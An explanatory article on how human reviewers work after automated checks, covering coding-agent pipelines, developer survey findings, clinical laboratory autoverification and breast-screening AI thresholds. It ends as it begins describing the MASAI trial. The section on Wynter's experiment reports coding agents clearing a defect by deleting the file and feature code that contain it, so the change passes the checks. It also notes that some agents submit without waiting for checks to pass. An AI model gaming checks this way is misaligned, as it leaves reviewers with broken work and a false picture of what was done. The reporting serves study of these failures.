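# The role of the human reviewer in workflows where automated checks come first

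## Workflows in which automated checks come before a person

In many workplaces, a person now reviews work only after software has tested, scored or corrected it. Software teams, medical laboratories, some cancer-screening programmes and some benefits offices work this way. An automated check is software that examines work before a person does and passes it, flags it, scores it or sends it back, and the reviewer is the person who reviews it afterwards.

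The practice has moved fastest in software development because of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software with little step-by-step direction. An agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that is checked before it is added to the existing code. At the payments company Stripe, people merge more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, and they review every one, according to *Minions*, Stripe's account of its in-house agents.

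### One change, from the agent to the reviewer

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, rebuilt an internal dashboard with AI to see how far an agent could get on feedback from automated checks alone. She describes the experiment in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). At one point she changed the way a user of the dashboard picks a date range. Suppose an agent submits that change as a pull request. (Böckeler prefers to commit to the main branch directly, but GitHub and Stripe run much the same checks on pull requests.)

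The type checker checks that each part of the code supplies the kind of value the next part expects. It reports an error if, say, the new code passes a date to a function that accepts only text, or calls a function by its old name after the agent has renamed it. The agent reads the error, edits the code and runs the type checker again without involving a person.

A linter flags code that would run but contains patterns a team has ruled out, such as very long functions or functions with too many branches. Böckeler rewrote some of the linter's messages for the agent. The standard message for an overlong function gives only its length and the limit. She added that the function may be doing too many things, asked the agent to decide whether to split it, and allowed a slightly higher limit where splitting makes no sense. The agent then either splits the function or leaves a visible exception in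 the code, and Böckeler found those exceptions a good place to start her review. A companion tool enforced rules about which folders may import code from which. The agent broke these rules a handful of times and used the error messages to fix the code.

Tests run parts of the program and compare the results with expected ones. If an old test fails after the change to the date range, either the agent has broken something or the expected result is out of date. The agent must decide which before editing anything, and it sometimes decides wrongly. Stripe has over three million tests, too many to run on one machine, so an agent there first repeats the quick linting locally and then pushes its change to continuous integration, the shared service that builds and tests every proposed change. If a failing test has a known fix, the system applies it. Otherwise the agent gets one more attempt. After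 the second round the change goes to a person, because Stripe sees diminishing returns in further rounds.

Many teams add an AI reviewer. GitHub's coding agent has another AI tool review its change before the pull request opens. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) lists security scans that run alongside this review, including one for passwords and keys left in the code. In one session that GitHub describes, the agent's self-review flagged a needlessly complicated way of joining pieces of text, and the agent simplified it. Böckeler explained in a 2026 interview with SE Radio that some teams give the review to a separate agent that hasn't seen the earlier conversation, and sometimes to a different model.

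By the time the reviewer opens the pull request, most of the type errors, overlong functions, broken tests and clumsy expressions are gone. In the real change, Böckeler noticed that a small adjustment to the date range had touched more than 40 files, because the program passed the same few values separately through every layer. None of the checks above counts the files a change touches.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tests how often agents repair defects with and without feedback from an automated checker. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and set three Claude models to work on them, five times per pull request. When the agents reviewed the change themselves, they produced a working repair in 26% to 46% of runs, depending on the model. When a commercial checker gave them the location of each defect and the goal of the repair, the range rose to 69%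 to 93%. Wynter's company sells that checker, so an independent replication would be useful.

The same experiment showed that a change can pass the checks and still be wrong, because an agent can clear a defect by deleting the new file that contains it, along with the feature code in it. With the checker's test for deleted files switched off, the three models removed part of the feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs. With the test on, the counts fell to 7, 2 and 0.

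Some agents do not wait for automated checks to pass. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent-written pull requests, and 99 of them had failed automated builds or tests.

### Two kinds of check, two kinds of error

The type checker, the linter and the tests are deterministic checks, which always give the same result on the same input. The AI reviewer is a model-run check. It can assess meaning, which a linter cannot, but it may give a different result on a second run. When Böckeler had a model review the structure of her dashboard twice, the second run found a problem that the first had missed. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, because her tests ran deterministically but an AI had written them and so determined what they tested.

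An instruction differs from both because the agent receives it before acting. A typical example is a text file of coding conventions that the agent reads at the start of a session.

A flagged item is work that the checks have marked as suspect, and a passed item is work they have let through. A false alarm is a sound item that a check flags. For example, one AI analysis counted a component that Böckeler had added on purpose among the dashboard's biggest problems. A miss is a faulty item that a check lets through. To look for misses in her test suite, Böckeler used a tool that plants small faults in the code and reruns the tests. In one file, the tests executed every statement, which looks like full coverage, but failed to detect 13 of the planted faults.

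The balance between the two errors depends on the check. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers judged whether benchmark programs were correct. They flagged 10.6% of the sound programs under the plainest prompt and 16.0% under the fullest one, and let through only about 1% of the faulty programs. Wynter also ran nine free deterministic tools on the planted defects, and together they found 8 of the 31. These results don't show that AI reviewers miss less in general, because most of Wynter's defects broke a rule specific to one project, such as a ban on console output in part of the code, and general-purpose tools don't come with such rules.

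### Böckeler's guides and sensors

Böckeler (2026) combines these pieces into one model in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*. Guides steer the agent before it acts, and sensors observe what it has done and give it feedback to correct itself. Together they form what she calls a harness. Strictly, a harness is everything in an agent except the AI model, but she focuses on the outer part that users build for their own code. From here on, "instructions" means guides and "checks" means sensors, although "instructions" is slightly imprecise because her guides also include deterministic tools, such as scripts that rewrite old code in bulk.

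She argues that a team needs both instructions and checks. Without instructions, an agent keeps making the same mistakes and repairing them, and without checks, nobody finds out whether the instructions worked. Where each check goes then depends on its speed and cost. Deterministic checks take milliseconds to seconds and can run on every change, while model-run checks are slower and more expensive, so a team has to ration them.

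Böckeler then took a list of failures she had earlier seen coding agents make and asked which checks would catch each one.

| How far checks catch it | Failures |
|---|---|
| Deterministic checks catch it reliably | Duplicate code, overly complex functions, missing test coverage, drift from the intended architecture, style violations |
| Model-run checks catch it in part | Code that repeats the same logic in different words, redundant tests, brute-force fixes, over-engineered solutions |
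| Neither catches it reliably | Wrong diagnosis of a problem, over-engineering and unnecessary features, misunderstood instructions |

One experienced engineer did this sorting, and she gives no counts. Over-engineering appears in two rows, which seems reasonable because a model can often detect that a function is more elaborate than its job requires, but the code doesn't show whether anyone wanted the feature.

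The top row also applies only if somebody has written the rule. Böckeler's own linter had its limits on function length and complexity switched off by default. Wynter's nine free tools also ran with their default settings, without the projects' own rules, which probably explains much of their poor performance. The commercial checker, which reports breaches of project rules, found all 31 defects.

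The bottom row matters most for a reviewer. Suppose the agent misreads the request about the date range and builds a filter by calendar month when the user wanted any two dates. The code passes the type checker and the linter, and it passes the new tests because the agent wrote them on the same misreading. Böckeler goes further and says no check can establish correctness if the person never clearly specified what they wanted. She says teams commonly rely on AI-written tests, plus some manual testing, to establish that a program does what it should, and she thinks this puts too much faith in the AI-written tests.

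### In the loop, on the loop, outside the loop

Some failures will get past the automated checks and reach a person or, if no one looks, the users. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026), a colleague of Böckeler's at Thoughtworks, discusses where that person should be in relation to the loop in which agents write, test and revise code. A person in the loop acts as a gatekeeper and inspects what the agents produce, at the extreme line by line. A person on the loop builds and maintains the specifications, checks and workflow guidance that govern the agents. A person outside the loop says what the software should do and leaves the agents to build it, which programmers call vibe coding.

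People in the loop and on the loop are easiest to tell apart by how they respond to a bad result. In the case of the 40 files, someone in the loop fixes the code, either by rewriting it so that the values are passed together as one object or by telling the agent to do so, which Morris treats as equivalent. Someone on the loop fixes the process that produced the code, perhaps by adding an instruction to group such values or a regular AI review of the program's structure, so that the next change is smaller. Someone outside the loop tries the date picker, asks for another version if it doesn't work properly, and never learns about the 40 files.

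Morris wants people "on the loop", improving the instructions and checks that guide agents. Agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so a reviewer who reads every line becomes the bottleneck. Leaving agents to work alone can also slow them down, because they work faster and get stuck less often in well-structured code, and somebody has to keep it that way. He expects agents to take over part of the job on the loop too, first by proposing improvements to their own instructions and checks and later by applying some of them without asking. For routine work, he suspects the result may look much like vibe coding.

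This argument is persuasive about where effort is most useful, but it is a weaker reason to stop looking at individual items. If no check reliably catches a misunderstood instruction, somebody has to read at least some of the work to discover that the process needs fixing. Stripe's engineers review every agent-written pull request and also write the rule files that the company's agents read.

### Older versions of the same arrangement

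Software teams were running automated checks before human review long before they had coding agents. Earlier, human review came before testing. In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection, in which a small team with assigned roles met to examine a program, and he reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this order reversed. After GitHub popularised the pull request from 2008, busy projects increasingly required builds and tests to pass before anyone reviewed a change, which left reviewers more time for design. Teams now connect compilers, linters and tests to the coding agent itself, so that a failure triggers a correction straight away, as Thoughtworks' *Feedback sensors for coding agents* (2026) explains.

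In clinical laboratories, software can release a test result without human review if the result satisfies every rule. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory has screened results this way since about 2000 (Titus, 2022), and *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (Neeley, 2006) sets out a general guideline for such rules. The rules check, for instance, whether a result lies within set limits and whether it has changed sharply since the patient's last test. Under Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), critical values, which call for urgent medical attention, should always go to a person. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, Çinpolat (2026) found that software at a Turkish university hospital released 71% of individual results but only 21% of sample tubes, presumably because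 one held result is enough to bring a tube to a specialist. The specialist also sees which rule held the result.

At Stripe, a person still reviews items that pass the automated checks, while in the laboratory a passed result goes straight to the doctor who ordered it. An organisation anywhere between those two has to choose which items a person reviews, and the reviewer has to examine them knowing what the checks concluded. Some items will require judgment calls, which are decisions that the existing rules do not settle. A reviewer who keeps making the same correction can codify it by turning it into an instruction or a check for later work. Those rules then need to be tested, maintained and eventually retired. Areas where a single miss does serious or irreversible harm need their own validation. Someone must also measure what the checks and the reviewer miss, and decide when a person's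 approval counts as oversight.

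## How reviewers' work changes when checks run first

Once software has dealt with type errors, style and failing tests, a reviewer should in theory have more time for larger questions, such as whether a change is well designed and whether anyone needs it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large multinational software company whether this is happening. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

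The researchers started by interviewing 24 people, most of them from the top of a list of the busiest review commenters in two very large code repositories. They then turned the themes of the interviews into an anonymous survey, emailed it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 322 people answered those about the reviewer's role.

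Of those 322, 71% agreed that their review had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. On a separate item, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

Respondents compared their work before and after AI-assisted coding. Automated checks increased over that period, but so did the amount of code to review, so the 71% can't be credited to the checks alone.

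### Why the shift is happening

Newman and colleagues conclude that AI makes the shift possible, forces it on reviewers and makes it harder to carry out. The shift is possible because AI review removes many small defects before a person opens the pull request. Interviewees who trusted AI to do this said they could review at a higher level with less worry.

Reviewers with too many pull requests can't read them all line by line, so they have to choose what to concentrate on. Authors are also in a hurry. One interviewee said that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Some of the higher-level work has also moved into review, because an author with a coding agent can build a prototype without first discussing the design. In a survey, 44% of respondents said authors now discuss design with them less in advance (20% disagreed). The reviewer then sees the design for the first time together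 with the finished code.

Reviewers have a harder time judging the intent behind a change when nobody had one. Among respondents, 49% said that authors now fail to explain or justify a change more often, while 26% said less often. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something a certain way and hearing that the AI did it and they had left it like that. Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a change partly from what they knew of the author. One reviewer said that when an agent is involved, every change needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

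The table gives a selection of the changes that respondents reported. Most items had between about 240 and 320 answers.

| Since AI-assisted coding began | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume of reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
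| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| The reviewer has less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Pull requests lack evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistake recur across pull requests | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacks context the reviewer needs | 20% | 47% |

Subtle errors are a particular problem for someone reviewing after automated checks, because code that contains them often builds and passes its tests. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Mentoring also suffers, partly because the author may just hand the reviewer's comments to an agent. One senior developer described the role as a pass-through to language models.

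The last two rows of the table show improvements, but interviewees complained about repeated mistakes and about descriptions that left out the reason for a change. The interviewees were mostly senior, had unusually heavy review loads and in some cases worked on old code, where AI tools do worse. The typical reviewer at this company may therefore be somewhat better off than the interviews suggest.

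All of this evidence comes from one company, where developers have plenty of access to AI and encouragement to experiment with it. It also rests on what people remember and report, and nobody compared the comments these reviewers wrote before and after. The response rate was 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished. It's hard to guess which way that biases the answers, because people who are fed up with review may be more eager to reply, but the most overloaded may not have had time.

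### Why AI review did not go with an easier workload

AI review seems like the obvious remedy if volume is the problem. At the company, 82% of respondents had used AI for their own reviewing, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their review, and 68% said it had made them faster.

Yet Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI for review, or saw its comments more often, had less difficulty keeping up. They tried four measures of use and exposure, and the only statistically significant result was that people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

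This doesn't show that AI review makes things worse, because the people with the most to review are probably the ones who turn to it for help. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that code review could fill eight hours a day. But AI comments also create work. Among respondents, 54% said the comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% said they were too long or complex that often, and 28% said they were hard or slow to verify that often. Also, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. This concern is about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

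A correlation can't separate these explanations, because each would produce similar numbers. "Difficulty keeping up" is also hard to measure, since a reviewer with AI may feel as stretched as a colleague without it while getting through twice as many pull requests. A company could learn more by giving AI review to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing their backlogs and missed defects with those of the teams still waiting.

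Respondents had clearer views about what else helps. From the strategies they had used or seen, they picked the two most helpful:

- 27% chose an expectation that authors review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with an AI reviewer.
- 26% chose more context on what the author intended and why.
- 19% chose better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code.
- 16% chose management that encourages or rewards review.
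- 15% chose a rule that a pull request must be ready, with a passing build for instance, before anyone asks for a review.

Self-review by the author or an AI tool was also the top strategy for AI review. One engineering manager asks the team to run a shared review agent before opening a pull request, then runs the same review again to see who ran it.

The ranking favours common strategies, since respondents were unlikely to vote for one they had never encountered. Training and knowledge-sharing sessions got only 10% of the votes, but they may deserve a higher place because only 12% of respondents had come across any. The votes are also opinions about what helps, and the study did not test whether any of the strategies leads to better reviews.

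The second and third items on the list supply information that the checks lack.

### What AI reviewers and human reviewers comment on

AI review can free people for other concerns only if AI and human reviewers notice different things, or if the AI notices most of what people would have said. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between AI and human reviews in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*.

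The researchers began with 1,313 comments that human reviewers had left on real pull requests and kept those that raised a specific, checkable problem. A language model wrote a test for each one that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. After further filtering, 234 comments on 184 pull requests remained. Four AI reviewers then examined the same pull requests. A coding agent revised the code according to each AI reviewer's comments, and if the revised code passed the test, that reviewer got credit for finding the problem the human had found.

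The four AI reviewers each caught between 20% and 32% of the issues the human reviewers raised, and together they caught 41.5%. Most of their other comments still had some value. Two of the researchers read 92 AI comments from six pull requests and judged 77 useful. The AI reviewers wrote more than people did about testing and robustness (handling unusual inputs and other edge cases), and much less about design, documentation and maintainability.

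There are reasons to treat the 41.5% as a rough figure. Most of the tests check the text of the code for a particular fix, which understates how well the AI reviewers do. In one example, a human reviewer wanted a field with a length limit replaced by one without a limit. Claude Code spotted the same limit but failed the test because it suggested raising or documenting it. On the other hand, the researchers had to exclude comments that no test could capture, which would have included questions such as "do we need this at all?" The benchmark also used models from the time of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones would probably score higher.

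AI reviewers miss some small issues as well as high-level ones. In one project, a human reviewer asked the author to detect a notebook environment the way the existing code already did. This is a tiny point, but making it requires knowing the project. "Higher-level concerns" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the checks leave to human reviewers, which includes design and purpose but also small pieces of local knowledge that nobody has written down.

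### Earlier evidence from static analysis and continuous integration

Well before AI reviewers were common, researchers asked similar questions about static analysers, tools such as linters that examine code without running it. In *Evaluating How Static Analysis Tools Can Reduce Code Review Effort* (2017), Singh, Sekar and colleagues ran an analyser called PMD on 92 pull requests to Java projects and compared its warnings with 274 comments from human reviewers. PMD raised the same issue as 43 of the comments, or 16%. Another 692 warnings matched no comment, so an author would have had to read through many warnings to save the reviewer a few comments.

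Results were a little better for the narrower set of comments about code that was hard to understand. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024), four linters together had rules for 89 of 323 such problems.

These figures describe the tools with the rules they had. In *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, Mehrpour and LaToza (2023) asked what such tools could detect if somebody wrote every rule that static analysis can express. They examined 1,323 defects that reviewers had found and put the upper bound at 76%. The samples differ, so subtracting 16 from 76 would be misleading, but deterministic checks could evidently have done a good deal of what reviewers were doing by hand. The remaining defects needed judgement, for example about whether a constant's name fits the way the program uses it.

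Checks run by AI models can cover some of what traditional static analysis leaves to human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, an AI reviewer that comments on breaches of written best practices. Three experienced builders of static analysers judged that 33 of the 50 practices it flagged most often were beyond traditional static analysis. For instance, a linter can check that a comment exists, but not whether it is clear.

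Reviewers may turn to harder problems once the easy comments are gone, as Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik expected when they began *The silent helper* (2020). They studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted continuous integration and found that people discussed pull requests less afterwards. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) reports the drop as about one review comment per pull request. The number of updates authors made to their pull requests did not fall to match, which Cassee and colleagues took to mean that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

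In apparent contrast, Rahman and Roy (2018) found in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* that projects that ran automated builds frequently had significantly more review comments than projects that rarely did. But they compared different projects, and a busy project with many active members is likely to build often and have many comments anyway. The before-and-after comparison therefore seems a better guide to the effect of adoption. Neither comparison shows what the comments were about, if all it has is a count. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers had moved on to harder problems, or just that they had less to say.

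### Causal claims that still need testing

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which causes developers believe in. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then built a map, largely by hand, of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

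Several of these relationships match what Newman's respondents reported. A higher review load makes people review less deeply and reduces their motivation. Agent-written code tends to look clean and idiomatic, which makes reviewers less vigilant. Shallow review then gives reviewers less chance to build the skill they need for later reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that when the volume of changes and automated review push people towards reviewing intent and architecture, "comprehension debt" builds up even if reviewers pay close attention. Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team is responsible for and the code it understands. If they are right, the problem wouldn't be visible in any single review, because a reviewer could make good decisions about the design of every change and still not understand the code well enough to deal with a failure.

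Survey evidence is inconclusive on whether code review has become less valuable for maintaining reviewers' understanding of the codebase. In Newman's study, 43% agreed that it had and 38% disagreed. A more direct test would randomly assign similar changes to line-by-line or design-level review, then ask the reviewers some weeks later to find a fault in the code.

Agarwal and colleagues say that they are proposing a theory and have not tested it. Their sources lean towards enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some of the posts may be AI-written, so a claim can appear in many threads without being true.

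Their own attempt to use harder data shows why it is difficult to do better. On GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, in 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 22%. Agent-written changes therefore get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

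### The same shift in the clinical laboratory

Laboratories that release test results automatically offer some evidence on whether these changes are specific to software. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for thyroid tests at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Over three months in 2022, the system processed 57,488 specimens, released 75.2% of them and held the rest for a person to review.

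The researchers then looked at a sample of 381 held cases. Of these, 36 (9.4%) were held only because a value lay outside a preset range. The others needed a repeat test or a look at the patient's other results and clinical information. They also found that some ranges were too strict. After the laboratory adjusted these ranges, the share of specimens released automatically rose to 77.8%.

Specialists mostly stop seeing routine results, and the results they still review tend to need context. Rimac and colleagues recommend that laboratories set out a procedure for results the software has not released, such as checking earlier results, talking to the ward or asking for a new sample. In the Turkish hospital Çinpolat describes, the software had no access to diagnoses, so a low thyroid hormone result went to a specialist even when doctors already knew that the patient had an underactive thyroid.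 The software released fewer than half of the glucose results, mainly because it had no record of whether the patient had fasted. A person can resolve such cases quickly, but the software could too if it had the data, so this part of the specialist's work may well shrink.

The laboratory cases only partly resemble software development. The Turkish hospital ran about the same number of tests before and after the change, while the reviewers in Newman's survey faced a growing number of pull requests. Neither laboratory study recorded how specialists divided their time before and after. Çinpolat writes that staff could give more time and attention to critical results, but the study measured speed. The median time to a verified result fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones.

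## Choosing which items a person reviews

Suppose a check examines 10,000 items, of which 200 (2%) are faulty. It catches 80% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so it flags 160 faulty items and 490 sound ones. About one in four of these 650 flagged items is faulty. The check passes the other 9,350 items, of which 40 (about one in 234) are faulty.

The next decision is how much of each queue a person should read. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where later diagnoses reveal many cancers that the software and radiologists missed.

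### Two queues, two jobs

A reviewer finds a fault in about one of every four flagged items and spends most of the time clearing false alarms. The check often indicates what triggered the flag, which gives the reviewer a place to start. The main danger is dismissing a correct flag along with the wrong ones. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two British screening centres, making a further human decision on whether to recall each woman for more tests. They removed false alarms that the AI had raised, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found later.

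Among items that pass the automated checks, faults are so rare that a reviewer can work for hours without seeing one, and people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital practice's normal workload over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed only 12%.

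The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. They missed 7% when half the images contained a target, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

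Some queues of flagged items contain nearly as few real problems as the items that passed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system in Aberdeen that flagged 1,345 women whom routine double reading had already cleared. A further human review led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 122 flagged cases. The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged cases. The first two readers had already found most of the detectable cancers, so a flagged case was much less likely to be cancer than it would have been before their review.

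### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing when

chance that the item is faulty × chance that the reviewer catches the fault × loss avoided > cost of the review.

If a reviewer catches 60% of faults and a review costs $20, the chance of finding a fault in a passed item from the example is 1/234 × 0.6, or about one in 390. The review is therefore worth its cost only if catching the fault avoids a loss of more than about $7,800. For a flagged item, the threshold is only about $135. An error that would cost a few hundred dollars therefore justifies reviewing the flagged items but not the passed ones.

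The break-even loss depends as much on the catch rate as on the fault rate. If the reviewer finds only 30% of the faults in the passed queue, the break-even loss doubles to about $15,600. A team that measures its reviewers on flagged items and assumes they do equally well on passed ones will overestimate the value of reviewing passed items.

Manufacturers have long used a simpler version of this rule. The statistician W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is above that ratio, it is cheaper to inspect every part, and if it is below, it is cheaper to inspect none. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) works through the rule assuming that inspection is always correct. That assumption fails for human reviewers, so the rule above includes a catch rate.

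Deming's rule also treats all parts as equally likely to be defective. If a check scores each item, a team can avoid this limitation by applying the rule separately to each range of scores. Papadakis, who examined several manufacturing cases in 1985, pointed out that the rule also assumes continuous monitoring, so that no batch from an out-of-control process reaches the inspector. This assumption is harder to avoid. A software team that stops reviewing passed items because few of them were faulty last year has no such protection if it has since switched to a different coding agent.

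The loss is usually the hardest term to estimate. Baudin thinks most of the cost of a defective part is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. One alternative is to infer the value of avoiding a miss from what experts already do. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier estimate for American breast screening. In that estimate, finding a cancer rather than missing it is worth 162 times as much as clearing a healthy woman rather than recalling her. The estimate assumes that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

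Fan and colleagues applied this weight, which counts one missed cancer as equal to 162 false alarms, to a study in which an AI system would have removed 19.3% of mammograms before anyone read them. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, would have fallen from 90.6% to 90.1%. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, would have risen from 93.5% to 94.2%, because some of the removed mammograms had led to needless recalls. Among 10,000 women, about 70 of whom have cancer, this means about 70 fewer false alarms and about 0.35 more missed cancers. Those missed cancers count as much as 57 false alarms, which offsets most of the gain, and Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement.

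This calculation leaves out the time radiologists save, which is the main reason to remove mammograms. Where time is scarce, the threshold may depend on how many cases staff can review. One screening site described in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) made its AI system more selective before live use because of the staff's workload. The share of cases flagged for an extra review fell from about 11% in the pilots to 7.4%. This is a sensible way to use a fixed number of hours, provided someone also works out what the site would gain from adding hours.

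### What a threshold leaves unread

The false omission rate is the share of passed items that are in fact faulty. In the opening example it is 40 out of 9,350, or 0.43%. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, define three versions of it for a screening programme in which nobody reads the mammograms that the AI passes:

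- The gross false omission rate is the share of passed mammograms that show or precede a cancer.
- The net rate leaves out the cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway.
- The adjusted rate also subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists find in the remaining mammograms because they have fewer to read and a larger share of them contain cancer.

The net rate is the chance that a passed item is faulty multiplied by the chance that a reviewer would have caught the fault. It is closely related to the decision rule.

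Bernstein and colleagues calculated these rates from 114,229 mammograms that radiologists at one American institution had already read. In 864 cases, the woman received a diagnosis of breast cancer within 12 months. The radiologists had recalled 716 of these women and missed 148. The researchers scored every mammogram with Mirai, an open-source AI model that estimates the risk of breast cancer over the next year. They worked out what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms below a given score.

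| | Threshold that removes 75% | Threshold that removes 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms nobody reads | 85,220 | 41,127 |
| Cancers among them (gross rate) | 223 (0.26%) | 49 (0.12%) |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had found (net rate) | 141 (0.17%) | 30 (0.07%) |
| Additional misses if radiologists improve by 30% (adjusted rate) | 121 (0.14%) | 0 (0.00%) |

The last row shows the additional misses if radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the mammograms they would still read. At the 75% threshold, they had missed 66 such cancers, so they would gain 20, and the additional misses would fall from 141 to 121. At the 36% threshold, they had missed 129, so they would gain 39. That is more than the 30 lost, and the researchers report the result as zero.

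This is a simulation, and it did not test whether radiologists would read differently. The 30% is an assumption that Bernstein and colleagues chose "for illustrative purposes only", and they also give results for 10%, 50% and 70%. At the 36% threshold, radiologists must find about 23% of the cancers they currently miss for the programme to miss no more cancers than before. If they find only 10%, the programme misses 17 more. At the 75% threshold, the programme would miss 75 more cancers than before even if radiologists found all 66.

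There is some reason to doubt the 30% figure. It rests partly on Evans and colleagues' observation that people find more cancers when cancers are more common, but that study compared sessions in which 1% and 50% of cases had cancer. Removing 36% of the mammograms only raises the share with cancer from 0.76% to 1.1%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest measuring the effect by having radiologists read the same images without AI and then with it at different thresholds.

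The study's data are more informative about how well people review passed items, because the radiologists actually read them. They found 90% of the cancers above the 75% threshold but only 63% of those below it. Cancers that the AI scores as low risk therefore tend to be harder for radiologists too, and the reviewer's 60% catch rate in the opening example looks realistic.

Averages can also mislead. Reading all 85,220 mammograms below the higher threshold found 141 cancers, or one for every 600 readings. Finding one took about 1,370 readings among the 41,127 mammograms with the lowest scores, but about 400 among the 44,093 between the two thresholds. A clinic might reasonably read the mammograms between the thresholds and skip the lowest-scoring ones, an option it would overlook if it treated everything below 75% as one group.

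The false omission rate, which is the share of passed items that are faulty, can be low simply because few items are faulty. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. In a study of visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, 0.08% of the X-rays that the software passed were abnormal, and in an Indian study 0.10% were. Yet the software missed 4% of the abnormal X-rays in the Emirates and a third of them in India. Only 0.3% of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, so even a poor check would have had a low false omission rate. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of faulty items in the whole workload.

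Thresholds chosen from old data may need adjusting once the system is live. When 12 British sites tried out Google's mammography system, its scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). In Aberdeen, the system recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in earlier data from the same site.

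### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on routing by score comes from a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software could also highlight suspicious areas in mammograms scored 8 or above.

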